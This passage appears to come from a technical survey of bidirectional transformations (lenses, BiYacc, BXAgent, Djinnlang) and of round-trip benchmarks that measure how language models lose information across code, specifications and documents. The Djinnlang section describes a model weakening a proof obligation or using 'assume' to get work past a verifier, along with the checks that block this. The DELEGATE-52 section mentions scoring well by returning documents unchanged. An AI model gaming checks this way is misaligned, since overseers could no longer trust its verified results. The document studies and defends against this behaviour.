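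The guarantee covers only grammars in which each text has a single reading, or in which extra rules select one. If a program's rules do not cover some kind of text or tree, the parser or printer returns no result for it. Comments can also disappear where the edit changes the structure, because BiYacc writes new text wherever the old text no longer fits the tree. A comment between the plus sign and the second 1, for example, would have disappeared.

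The two laws allow this. They would even allow a printer that deleted every comment in a file after any change to the tree, just as they allowed the put that switched a service's storage when its limit changed. *Retentive Lenses* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proposes another law to prevent this. Its get returns the tree along with links between parts of the text and parts of the tree. When someone edits the tree, an editing tool updates the links, and put must keep every linked part of the old text. For example, if a restructuring tool swaps the two sides of a sum, a linked negation must keep its comment and remain a negation.

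Zhu, Yang and colleagues prove that every program in their language satisfies the new law, and they use the language to restructure code in a subset of Java 8. The protection depends on the links, so an ordinary lens with no links satisfies the law trivially. Chaining two lenses can also lose links if the lenses divide the middle tree into different parts. The new law is much more useful for a coding agent than GetPut alone, because it still applies when the view changes. But a person or tool has to record which parts of the program a change should leave alone.

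A printer can preserve every comment even when the new tree is wrong. If the compiler had wrongly simplified `1 + 1` to `3`, BiYacc would have printed `(3 + (a))`, and both laws would still have held.

### Lenses that work only for some edits

A lens can become complicated if its put must give a sensible result for every possible view. In *Contract lenses*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2023) instead state which edits a lens handles. They start with a simple lens that applies another lens to each item in a list. Its put always returns a list of the same length as the old source. If the old source is [1] and someone changes the view to [2, 3], put returns [2], so the 3 is lost and PutGet fails.

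They fix this by attaching two conditions, called contracts, to each lens. The view contract defines which changes to the view are allowed, here those that keep its length the same. The source contract guarantees a property of the resulting change to the source, here that it also preserves length. PutGet only has to hold for edits that meet the view contract. GetPut has to hold when the source contract allows the source to stay unchanged.

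Contracts make it possible to join such lenses safely. Consider a source that is a list of lists. One lens extracts the first item of each, and another keeps only the even numbers:

[[1, 9], [2, 8], [4, 7]] → [1, 2, 4] → [2, 4].

If someone changes the view to [6, 4], the second lens replaces 2 with 6 and restores the odd number, which gives [1, 6, 4]. The first lens then restores the other item in each pair, giving [[1, 9], [6, 8], [4, 7]].

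The second lens's contract requires every number in the new view to be even and the view to keep its length. If an edit meets this contract, the middle list also keeps its length, as the first lens requires, so the combined lens is lawful for every such edit. Deleting the 4 would violate the contract. Changing 2 to 3 would also violate it, because the next get would filter out the 3.

Zhang and colleagues prove that contracts that match in this way always yield a lawful combination, and checked the proofs with the Agda proof assistant. In an agent's chain of steps, a contract would let a team check an assumption that would otherwise go unstated. For example, a coding step could declare that it handles only changes to limits and storage. A planning step that might add waiting times would then fail the check when someone joined the two steps, before any waiting time was lost. However, the contract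 excludes edits that requesters may well want, such as adding an item to a list.

When two views share a source, an edit to one sometimes has to change the other. Contracts do not help with this, but the lenses of Matsuda and colleagues, which let an edit leave parts of a view unspecified, can handle it. In their example, a to-do list has one view for unfinished tasks and another for tasks due today. If someone adds "Buy egg", due today, to the unfinished tasks, it should also appear among today's tasks.

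The edit to the first view requires only that the new task be present, and the second view has no requirements. A merge combines the two views' requirements. If one view requires a task to be present and the other requires it to be absent, the merge fails and put returns no result. Matsuda and colleagues call this the first lens framework that passes edits between views in this way, guarantees that the edits are preserved, and still lets programmers combine small lenses into large ones. The same arrangement would suit a team that keeps a user guide and a technical reference for the same code, provided both documents have a precise structure.

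### What a guarantee leaves to the choice of get

In all these languages, the guarantee is only that put is consistent with get. Suppose the code of the rate-limited service stores both the limit and its scope, which is either "per user" or "all users together". Pdl's checker would accept a put that replaces the limit and keeps the scope, and would derive a get that reads only the limit. This put is valid even if the code has the wrong scope.

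The derived get is still useful because it shows exactly what the laws protect. A requester or developer can see that it returns a number and no scope, which is hard to learn from a list of passed tests. BIRDS also lets the programmer write the view they expect. If the strategy does not fit that view, BIRDS tries to derive a view that does. The programmer can then compare the two views, but someone still has to know that the scope belongs in the view.

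The table applies these results to four artefacts in a typical project. The entry on configuration files extends what Foster and colleagues did for bookmarks and address books. The entry on interface descriptions, which list the operations a service offers and the data each one accepts, is inferred from the results on program text.

| Artefact | What the language guarantees | What it restricts | Does it fit? |
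|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | GetPut and PutGet for every correctly typed combination of lenses | Settings form a tree with distinct names; `map` cannot handle values that depend on each other | Yes, for reading and changing individual settings |
| Database schema | For views of its tables, a checker decides whether a put is valid and derives get | No recursion or aggregation; joins and primary keys need a prover that may not finish | Yes for changes to rows, no for changes to the schema itself |
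| Interface description | Text and syntax tree stay consistent | The grammar must give each text one reading, and the rules must cover every form in use | Probably, for names and data types; not for what the operations do |
| General program | Text and syntax tree stay consistent; with links, chosen parts survive an edit | The same limits on the grammar; someone must maintain the links | Only for the form of the code, not its behaviour |

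## Systems that leave only part of the translation to a model

Lawful languages help only people who can write in them, and most requesters write in English. BXAgent, a code generator from Hof University of Applied Sciences, uses a language model to turn English into a small structured mapping and leaves nearly everything else to fixed programs. Djinnlang, a specification language from Harvard University, has a model write all the code, but a verifier checks it.

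### BXAgent: two-way code from an English paragraph

In *Let the Agent Sync*, Buchmann (2026) tested BXAgent on a benchmark with two registers of the same people. One register lists families and records each member as a father, mother, son or daughter. The other lists people as male or female, with their full names and birthdays. The registers are consistent when each family member matches exactly one person, with the right gender and name. Neither register can be derived entirely from the other, because only the person register has birthdays and only the family register shows who is a parent.

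The user gives BXAgent a formal description of each register's structure and a short English paragraph on how the two correspond. BXAgent then works in five stages:

1. A parser summarizes the classes and attributes in the two descriptions.
2. A language model reads the summary and the English paragraph, and returns a mapping in a fixed format. For example, the mapping links fathers and sons to male persons, and it contains one expression that builds a person's full name and others that split it up again.
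3. A checker looks for values that the mapping can compute in only one direction. It asks the user for the missing expression or fills the gap from preset parameters.
4. A fixed template turns the mapping into a Java class.
5. A compiler checks the class. If it does not compile, the model receives the error messages and can attempt up to three repairs.

For this benchmark, the model's first mapping compiled without repair.

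The template always produces the same code from the same mapping. In an earlier attempt, Buchmann built the code through a long series of chat prompts. The output varied between runs, and later prompts broke parts that had worked. With BXAgent, the model could still extract a different mapping from the same paragraph on another run. But BXAgent saves the mapping as a file, so a developer can correct it by hand and regenerate the code without calling the model again.

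If the model misreads the English, the mistake ends up in the mapping. The compiler rejects invalid Java, but it accepts a valid expression that computes the wrong value. Such an error could easily happen with this benchmark, because *The Families to Persons Case* (Anjorin and Buchmann, 2026) states that a person's family name comes first, but its diagram shows "Marge, Simpson". A mapping that followed the diagram in both directions would compile and pass a round-trip test, because the backward expressions would undo the forward one. Only a comparison with the expected name, "Simpson, Marge", would reveal the error.

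### How BXAgent lost a deletion

The benchmark has 50 tests. The 34 original tests cover converting one register into the other and updating it after edits on one side. The 2026 edition adds three round trips and 13 tests in which people have edited both registers before the tool runs. BXAgent passed 46 tests, including all the original tests and all three round trips. It also passed the four tests with conflicting edits, under a policy that gives the family register priority. All four failures involved non-conflicting deletions.

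For each matching pair of records, BXAgent stores an entry with a fingerprint of each record, a piece of text made from key attributes such as the name. If a fingerprint no longer matches its record, someone has edited the record. If someone deletes a record, its place in the entry becomes empty. BXAgent has to check every entry, so passing on one small edit among 10,000 families took 57 seconds. Building a new person register took only 0.87 seconds, but that would lose the birthdays.

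In one failed test, the Simpson family has Homer as father and Marge as mother. One edit deletes Homer from the family register and adds Ned Flanders. The other deletes both Homer and Marge from the person register. The right result is to add a person record for Ned and to delete Marge from the family register too. BXAgent does something else:

1. Marge's entry now has a family member but no person.
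2. BXAgent copies attributes between the registers before it handles deletions. While doing so, it finds Marge's family record without a matching person and creates a new person record for her.
3. By the time it looks for deletions, both places in the entry are full, so it finds nothing to delete.

Marge is now in both registers, so a consistency check would pass, but the deletion is lost. Buchmann traces all four failures to this order of steps and plans to process deletions first.

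This fault comes from the order of steps in the template, not from the language model. Every program that BXAgent generates will have it until someone corrects the template.

Buchmann (2026), in *The Families to Persons Case Revisited*, also ran the benchmark on rules written by hand in BXtendDSL, a specialized language. The rules passed 47 tests and mostly failed different ones than BXAgent did. In one of these, someone adds Homer as a father to the family register, and someone else adds "Simpson, Homer" to the person register. The BXtendDSL program creates a counterpart for each, which leaves the family with a father and a son both named Homer. BXAgent passes because it first looks for new records that match. A father and son can share a name, so the registers do not show whether the two editors meant the same Homer, but the test's designers decided that they did.

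A difference of one test is weak evidence about whether a model or a person should write the mapping. The results may also overstate how well both tools perform. Buchmann, the template's author, helped design the benchmark and wrote two of the four entries in the Transformation Tool Contest's *Solutions to Families to Persons (revisited 2026 edition)* (2026), and so knew what kinds of edits to expect. Beyond this benchmark, *BXAgent* (2026) reports correct results on one simpler database example.

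### Djinnlang: specifications that allow only one result

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which people write specifications and never code. To specify a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list, they write that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. A fixed translator converts this into Dafny and adds a set of proof obligations, which are statements that someone must prove. The language model then writes the code and proves, among other things, that:

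- the code's result always meets the specification;
- for every permitted input, some result meets the specification;
- for every permitted input, no two different results meet it.

Write q(x, o) when output o meets the specification for input x. The last obligation, which Henniger and colleagues call unambiguity, is then

if q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂.

Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates would fail here until the writer also specified the order of the output and the number of copies. Likewise, if the output is both of the service's rate limits, "free = 200" would fail until the writer said what happens to the paid limit.

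The writer may still settle the question wrongly. "One copy of each number, in the order in which the numbers first appear" is unambiguous but wrong for a requester who wanted [1,3,4].

An unambiguous specification also makes it safer to discard code and regenerate it. Foster and colleagues showed that this is lawful only if each specification corresponds to exactly one program. An unambiguous specification meets that condition if programs that return the same outputs for the same inputs count as the same program. The regenerated code may run at a different speed, but it will return the same results.

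A model that cannot prove an obligation might change the obligation instead. For the largest-number function, it could add a condition that the list has only one element, which makes the proof trivial. Djinnlang's checking command prevents this in four steps:

1. It translates the specification again, so that it never relies on an outdated or altered translation.
2. It searches the model's work for Dafny features, such as `assume`, that make the verifier accept a statement without proof.
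3. It checks that every obligation appears in the model's work word for word, apart from the parts the model had to fill in.
4. It runs the Dafny verifier, with a limit of 120 seconds per obligation.

With these steps, users do not need to trust the model or read its code. They must still trust the specification, any Dafny definitions it uses, the translator, Dafny and its provers, and the unverified code that handles input and output.

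The language cannot express requirements about speed, and it does not support concurrent programs with shared data, such as several copies of a service that keep a common count of requests.

Henniger and colleagues tested Djinnlang on a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved all 256 obligations. GPT-6 Astra also proved the 2,106 obligations for Djinnlang's own translator, at an estimated cost of $1,950. While the researchers were drafting the translator's specification, four obligations turned out to be unprovable because the draft was wrong. The results show that current models can do this work for programs with precise specifications. They are weaker evidence about ordinary business software, since the researchers chose the three test programs partly because they were easy to specify neatly.

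The verified programs also still differed widely in quality. For the compressor, Claude Fable 5.1 needed 6.3 hours and $236 to produce a first verified version, and GPT-6 Astra needed 23 minutes and about $9. But GPT-6 Astra's version crashed on all three large test inputs because it ran out of stack memory, which the specification does not mention. After one round of optimization, it compressed 4 MB of text in 25.6 seconds, compared with 0.63 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1's optimized version.

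Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same requirement in more than one way to catch mistakes in the specification itself. Their specification for printing a number calculates each digit and also requires each character to lie between 0 and 9. If the writer typed 100 instead of 10 in the calculation, the two lines would contradict each other for the number 42, and the proof that a result exists would fail. Repetition won't help if the writer misunderstands the requirement and makes the same mistake in both statements.

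If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the writer cannot tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is hard or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the four programs.

### When the model makes every translation itself

In *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti tested language models without any fixed translator. They were interested in changes that must spread across interfaces, configuration files and databases, but their experiment covers only class models and database schemas. A class model describes the kinds of objects in a program and how they relate, and a schema describes the tables that store them.

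They took ten matching pairs of class models and schemas and made ten kinds of edit to each pair by hand, such as renaming a class or splitting it in two. This gave them the correct class model and schema for every edit. Each of four language models then received the edited schema and one worked example, and wrote the matching class model. It then turned its own class model back into a schema. This produced 800 files in total.

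The researchers recorded whether each file contained the intended change and also scored the file line by line. The score is the number of correct lines minus the number of wrong, missing and harmful extra lines, all divided by the length of the file. A final schema that had lost the change scored zero. The table gives the average score across the ten kinds of edit.

| Language model | Change present in class model | Score of class model | Change present in final schema | Score of final schema |
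|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 88 of 100 | 59% | 82 of 100 | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75 of 100 | 53% | 70 of 100 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 74 of 100 | 25% | 68 of 100 | 16% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 55 of 100 | 29% | 46 of 100 | 22% |

All four models detected changes more reliably than they carried them through. When someone had split a class, GPT-5's class model always contained the split, but its average score was 11%. Splitting a class also means dividing its attributes and updating every reference to it, and the models often missed some of these edits. Renaming a class was much easier. Gemini 2.5 preserved every renaming through both steps, and its final schemas scored 99%.

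Files with serious mistakes could still look sound. In one case, Gemini 2.5 split the class Node into NodeMeta and NodeData, as intended, but wrongly made NodeData a subtype of NodeMeta. Its final schema contained the same false relationship, so the schema was consistent with the class model, and only a comparison with the correct files exposed the error.

The set-up may partly explain the low scores. The prompt did not include the old class model, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a schema doesn't contain everything needed to reconstruct one. BXAgent's task is easier in this respect because it reads both registers and its stored entries. The line-by-line score also counts harmless differences in wording as errors. All four language models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do much better. For these reasons, the scores cannot be compared directly with BXAgent's 46 out of 50.

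The same researchers have since moved closer to BXAgent's division of labour. In *Agentic Model Transformation* (Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti, 2026), language models build and repair translation programs instead of translating each file themselves. Early results show that this is possible, but that a program can run and produce correctly formatted files that omit part of the content.

### What a passed benchmark leaves open

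Passed tests prove only that a law holds for the inputs tested. BXAgent passed all three round trips, yet Buchmann describes two faults that none of the 50 tests would reveal. If two family members have the same name, their fingerprints can lead BXAgent to match the wrong records. If someone changes a person from male to female, BXAgent does not turn the corresponding son into a daughter.

The benchmark uses tests chosen to cover particular situations, so its pass rate cannot be used to estimate how often a tool fails on real edits. If a tool instead handled all 50 edits in a random sample of real edits correctly, one could say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 6% of all edits.

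A passed test is more informative about BXAgent's generated code than about a language model that translates each change itself. The generated code is an ordinary program, so it should give the same result every time, but a language model may translate the same change differently on the next run.

Because the template follows a known procedure, we can also reason about registers that nobody has tested. Suppose the registers are consistent, every pair has an entry, and nobody has edited anything since the last run. Then all the fingerprints match, no record is new or missing, and BXAgent skips every entry. It should therefore leave the registers unchanged, whatever they contain, as hippocraticness requires.

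Formal proof can establish such properties more firmly, but only those that someone has stated. Idani (2026), in *The BCerT Solution for Bidirectional Model-Driven Transformation*, wrote rules for the two registers and proved that they always preserve certain conditions, for example that matching records agree on gender. When two matching records have different names, one rule copies the name from the family register and another copies it from the person register, and both rules preserve the proved conditions. Idani therefore had to specify separately that deletions come first, then renamings, then new records. In this order, the rules passed all 13 tests with edits to both registers, in a version of the tests that Idani rebuilt for the proof tool.

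In Djinnlang, a specification can require a round trip. Henniger and colleagues specify a function that reads a number from text by requiring that printing the result gives back the same text. The model must also prove that no two numbers print as the same text, because otherwise the result would be ambiguous. Printing any whole number and reading it back therefore returns the original number, which no finite set of tests could establish. The simplest version of their function returns 0 for text that the printing function would never produce, so a user who types a space before 12 gets 0 even though the proof is correct.

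## Round-trip experiments that start from code or documents

Henniger and colleagues could prove that their round trip works for every whole number because a fixed program translates in each direction. When a language model translates instead, researchers have to run the round trip and compare the result with the original. In most such experiments on software, a model describes some code in prose and then writes new code from the description alone.

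This test resembles GetPut but is stricter. In GetPut, put can copy from the old code whatever the specification leaves out. The experimenters instead compare c with create(get(c)), where create has only the specification to work from. The two can match for every program only if get is invertible, meaning that no two programs share a specification. The same condition applies to teams that regenerate their code from scratch. If the experimenters compare only behaviour, two programs can share a specification, but only if they behave identically.

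A lens can therefore fail the experiment without breaking any law. Suppose the code of the rate-limited service has the settings (100, Redis) and the specification states only the limit. An agent given only "100" might write (100, memory). The new code differs from the original, but reading the limit from it still gives 100, as the law for create requires. The same agent might have kept Redis if it had seen the old code.

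Passing a round-trip test can be equally uninformative. If the "description" is a copy of the code, the test always passes. A round trip that starts from code also cannot detect a mistake already in the code, such as a limit applied to all users combined when the requester meant it to apply to each user separately.

### Describing code and writing it again

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, took the idea from property-based testing, which might check, for example, that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original. A model writes a description y of a piece of code x, then writes new code x̂ from y. The round-trip correctness of x is the fraction of sampled x̂ that pass all of x's unit tests. The researchers sampled three descriptions of each piece of code and one program from each description. They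 limited descriptions to 128 characters, which leaves little room for copying the code.

A model can guess some code from its surroundings without a description. To allow for this, Allamanis and colleagues repeated the second step with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the description and subtracted that score. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the best model they tested scored 40.2% with its own descriptions and about 10% without them. The weakest scored 8.3%, and its descriptions made no difference.

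Across seven models, the round-trip scores correlated closely with ordinary coding scores (r = 0.96), so the method is a reasonable way to rank models without hand-written answers. It is less useful for finding where information was lost, because a poor description and poor coding from a good description both lower the score.

A stricter comparison requires the result to be identical to the original, not just to behave like it. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) had models work through four compression algorithms without running any code. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into (a, 3), (b, 1). For each of 250 inputs, a model had to predict the compressed form and recover the original, sometimes given only the program for the opposite direction.

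The 15 models often succeeded in a single direction but failed the complete round trip, even with run-length encoding. Training on examples of the algorithms at work helped modestly, as did letting the models revise their answers, though the benefit stopped after one revision. Maveli and colleagues conclude that the models understand the two directions inconsistently. Part of the gap between single-direction and round-trip success may be simple arithmetic, since a model that gets each direction right for 80% of inputs could get both right for as few as 60%. The models had between 1 and 33 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind leading coding agents.

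### Rebuilding whole projects from a specification

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, scaled the experiment up to three well-known Python projects: Flask, Seaborn and Pytest. Their system, PROOF, writes a structured entry for every function. Each entry has six fields:

- what the function is for;
- its inputs and outputs;
- general properties, such as whether it has side effects;
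- the other functions it calls;
- the data it reads or changes;
- the errors it raises or handles.

A model, mainly Claude 5 Sonnet, then rebuilds the project from these entries without seeing the source. The score, called fidelity, is the share of the original project's passing tests that the rebuilt project also passes. After the first attempt, the system has two rounds to repair failures.

For Flask, fidelity was 84.9% at the first attempt and 100% after both repairs. For Pytest, the largest project, fidelity rose from 0% to 91.2% after one repair and 96.8% after two. The first Pytest specification did contain useful content, but Zhang and colleagues explain that a few errors in how the parts fit together made nearly every test fail. The percentage of passing tests is therefore a poor estimate of the percentage of requirements that survived.

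On Seaborn, they compared PROOF with three other ways of describing code. RepoAgent writes free-form documentation, and RPG-Encoder builds a graph of the project with short statements of purpose. *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, by Grynets, Piznak and colleagues at the software company EPAM (2026), proposes a neutral prose specification as the step between old and new code.

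| Method | Words in the Seaborn specification | Tests passed at first attempt | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOF | 126,743 | 83.5% | 100% |
| EPAM | 237,889 | 0% | 59.6% |
| RepoAgent | 549,948 | 30.0% | 51.3% |
| RPG-Encoder | 18,206 | 3.5% | 38.9% |

Length alone does not preserve behaviour, since the longest specification had over four times as many words as PROOF's and did much worse. But PROOF's specification is still too detailed to call a summary. It has about five words for every non-blank line of Seaborn, and it records which functions call which. The rebuilt code also closely resembled the original in structure, with similarity scores of 87% to 96% across the three projects. PROOF comes close to invertibility partly by keeping much of the design in the specification, so a requester would have to read that design too.

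Two features of the experiment may make the specifications look more complete than they are. The repair rounds change the specification as well as the code in response to failed tests, so only the first attempt measures what the original specification contained. The model has also probably seen these popular projects in training and could fill gaps in the specification from memory. The rival methods' low scores at the first attempt suggest that the model can't pass many tests from memory alone, but a run with empty descriptions, like the one by Allamanis and colleagues, would measure this directly. Scores also depend on the model. On Seaborn, PROOF's first attempt passed 72.1% of tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.7% with GPT-5.5 Medium.

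PROOF can also measure drift in projects where people edit the specification and an agent updates the code. It writes a fresh specification from the current code, rebuilds the project separately from the fresh and maintained specifications, and subtracts the maintained specification's fidelity score from the fresh one's. If the fresh specification scored 98% and the maintained one 91%, the drift would be seven percentage points.

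A developer who finds the drift too large can restore agreement by replacing the maintained specification with the fresh one. But if an agent dropped a requirement from the code three months ago, the maintained specification may be the only place that still contains it. Replacing that specification would delete the requirement, along with any reasons and priorities that were never in the code.

### Translating C to Rust with and without the code

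The experiments so far withhold the old code, so they cannot measure how much seeing it helps a translator. *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) compared translation with and without the old code. GPT-5.2 translated 300 short C programs into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, working from the C code, from a prose specification it had written from that code, or from both. In lens terms, working from the specification alone resembles create, and working from both resembles put. In each setting, the model had up to three attempts and saw the results of failed tests.

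The researchers then repeated the experiment with corrected specifications. To check a specification, the model wrote a new C program from it, and the researchers ran that program on the available tests. If the program failed, the model diagnosed the difference and revised the specification, up to three times.

| Input to the translator | Programs passing, original specifications | Programs passing, corrected specifications |
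|---|---|---|
| C code only | 291 of 300 | 296 of 300 |
| Specification only | 259 of 300 | 286 of 300 |
| Both | 288 of 300 | 295 of 300 |

The correction raised the pass rate for specifications alone from 86.3% to 95.3%, a gain of 27 programs. The result for C code alone also rose by five programs, even though that setting does not use a specification. Differences of about five programs are therefore probably due to chance, but the gain of 27 is well beyond that size.

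It may still overstate how much the specifications improved, because Tadesse and colleagues used the same tests to guide the corrections and to score the translations. They reduced the problem by giving the model only a diagnosis in words, not the tests, when it revised a specification. They acknowledge that the corrected specifications could still fit the tested behaviour better than the untested behaviour. A separate set of tests, held back until the end, would measure that difference.

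A poor specification did little harm when the translator also had the code. When the much weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the specifications, GPT-5.2 correctly translated 221 programs from the specification alone and 295 from the specification and the code together. An agent that updates existing code also has the code to work from, so a failed reconstruction from the specification alone is weak evidence that the agent would damage the code during an ordinary edit.

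One of the corrected specifications is for a C program that computes a cube root by starting from half the input and improving the estimate until it is close enough. The original specification asked for an approximation within the stated tolerance. The Rust program started from 1 instead and printed a different result, so it failed the tests. The corrected specification prescribes the starting value, the formula and the order of the steps.

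A requester who needs the same digits as before would welcome those additions. But if the requester only wants a cube root within the tolerance, the original specification stated the intent better, and the correction made an incidental detail of the C code a requirement. The tests cannot be used to tell which the requester wants, because they record what the old program did.

Leaving such details out also had benefits for modernizing code, where a round trip should not reproduce every detail of the original. In a manual review of 285 programs, translations from specifications replaced the original algorithm with a cleaner equivalent in 90.7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for translations from code. They also contained 14 "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust relaxes its safety checks, compared with 82 in the translations from code.

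### Editing a document and undoing the edit

DELEGATE-52, the benchmark in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, is closer to the lens test in which someone changes a specification and then changes it back. Each task pairs an instruction with its inverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files in date order. The model carries out the two instructions in separate sessions, so it cannot look back at the original. It then repeats this with other pairs, for up to ten round trips (20 interactions).

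A perfect model would return the original every time, because the researchers chose edits that lose no information or had the model save what would be lost. If the task reorders a document's sections, for example, the model records the old order in an extra file, which serves as a complement. A failure in this benchmark is therefore the model's error, whereas a model rebuilding code from a description may fail because the description left out necessary information.

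The documents come from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content and compares it with the original. In a recipe, 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg count as equal, but a change to 800 g lowers the score sharply. General-purpose comparisons were much less reliable. For documents of roughly equal length, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in these scores.

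The researchers tested 19 models. The table gives the average score of the best three, where 100% means that all the content survived.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These three lost about 25% of the content on average, and the 19 models together lost about half. Giving models tools for reading files, writing files and running code did not help, and GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with them. Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

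Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. Models did better on code and other structured material than on prose. This suggests that when a coding agent maintains both a program and a prose specification, repeated editing is more likely to damage the specification than the program.

The headline figure drew a lot of attention, and the researchers later published a clarification. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure whether users get what they want, and notes that commercial systems can reduce such losses by checking each step. The researchers deliberately kept their own tools simple.

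The best models in the experiment also date from early 2026. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so the 25% figure should not be applied to current models.

A model could score perfectly on DELEGATE-52 by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 steps. It found that models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, and only part of it in 16.7%. Partial attempts are usually easier to reverse, so they probably make the scores slightly too high.

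Two errors can also cancel each other out, for instance if a model converts a ledger to euros and back at the same wrong rate. The researchers think this is unlikely because models' errors vary randomly, but Mehta's results suggest that some errors recur.

### How errors accumulate

Small losses add up quickly over a chain of translation steps. If each step independently preserves each requirement with probability q, a requirement survives k steps with probability qᵏ. With 20 requirements, three steps and q = 0.99, the chance that all of them survive is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

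Real losses do not follow this formula closely. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip. At a constant rate it would have kept 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%. One likely reason is that the average mixes documents that survive almost any edit with others that lose content early. Short trials also predict the results of long ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but after ten, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 only to 64.1%.

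Most of the loss also comes in large drops. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, about 80% of the total loss came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points, while many other round trips left the document nearly intact. By the end, 55.2% of GPT 5.4's runs had included at least one such drop. A large loss in one step is easier to notice than twenty tiny ones, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who checks an agent's work, but a spot check of a few steps can easily miss the step where it happens.

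A model that only has to pass information on can do far better. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a model restate a work handover six times in succession, each time using only the previous version. The handover contained twelve facts, such as who owns a task and when it is due. With a strong model, questions about the facts were still answered correctly at least 97.3% of the time after the last restatement, whatever the format. Ordinary prose had no measurable loss when the model was told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell to between 61.2% and 81.7%.

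The small model's results depended heavily on format. With the facts in JSON, a structured data format with a fixed set of fields, only 80.0% survived the first restatement. But the model lost just 4.7 more points over the remaining five restatements, compared with 21.8 for free prose. A fixed template for specifications could similarly reduce losses once the information is in it, although the first conversion needs a careful check.

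Zeng contrasts these results with a study by Ao and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng suggests that the results differ because a strong model can copy facts easily but can lose much more when a stage transforms content. Turning a request into a specification, a plan and then code transforms the content at every step, so the near-perfect results for copying probably do not apply.

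Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. No structure could have corrected it, because nothing else in the message implied the right name. Similarly, a misreading that enters the specification will probably reach the plan and the code uncorrected.

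### Why passing the same tests is not enough

Zhang and colleagues use a project's existing tests as a sample of inputs, because nobody can compare two programs on every input. The rebuilt project may behave differently from the original where there are no tests.

Suppose the only test of the rate-limited service quickly sends 101 requests and checks that the service refuses the last one. New code that never resets its count when a new minute begins would pass, although it would refuse every request after the first 100. A second test that waits a minute before sending another request would catch this, but it would miss a service that loses its count whenever it restarts.

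Tadesse and colleagues point out a similar limit for specifications. If a program written from a specification passes the tests, the specification contains enough to reproduce the tested behaviour. But the specification may still contain false statements that no test checks, and a later reader will have no reason to doubt them.

One advantage of starting from code is that the original program supplies the right answer for any input. Researchers can therefore compare the old and new programs on thousands of generated inputs instead of relying on developers' tests. This works well for a function that sorts a list, but less well for a service whose behaviour depends on timing, stored data and other systems. Random inputs also rarely trigger a fault that occurs only at one particular value, such as the largest number a program can store.

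### Sampling a law

A team can treat a lens law as a property and test an agent against a random sample of cases. For the test that reverses an edit, one trial on the rate-limited service might go as follows:

1. Pick a past version of the code and a change to its specification at random from the project's history.
2. Have the agent update the code to match the changed specification, and check that it has done so.
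3. Restore the old specification and have the agent update the code again in a new session.
4. Compare the result with the code from step 1, and record a failure if they differ in a way that matters.

The check in step 2 is necessary because an agent that never changed anything would otherwise pass every trial.

Suppose the agent fails a fraction p of all such cases. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the p for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms gives

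n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. It would need about 3,000 clean trials to say the rate is under 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. If a team runs ten tasks 30 times each and the agent behaves the same way on every run of a task, the 300 trials contain no more information than ten, and the bound is about 26% instead of 1%. The ten round trips on one document in DELEGATE-52 are also not independent, because each starts from the document the previous one produced. It is better to run 300 different tasks than to repeat a smaller set.

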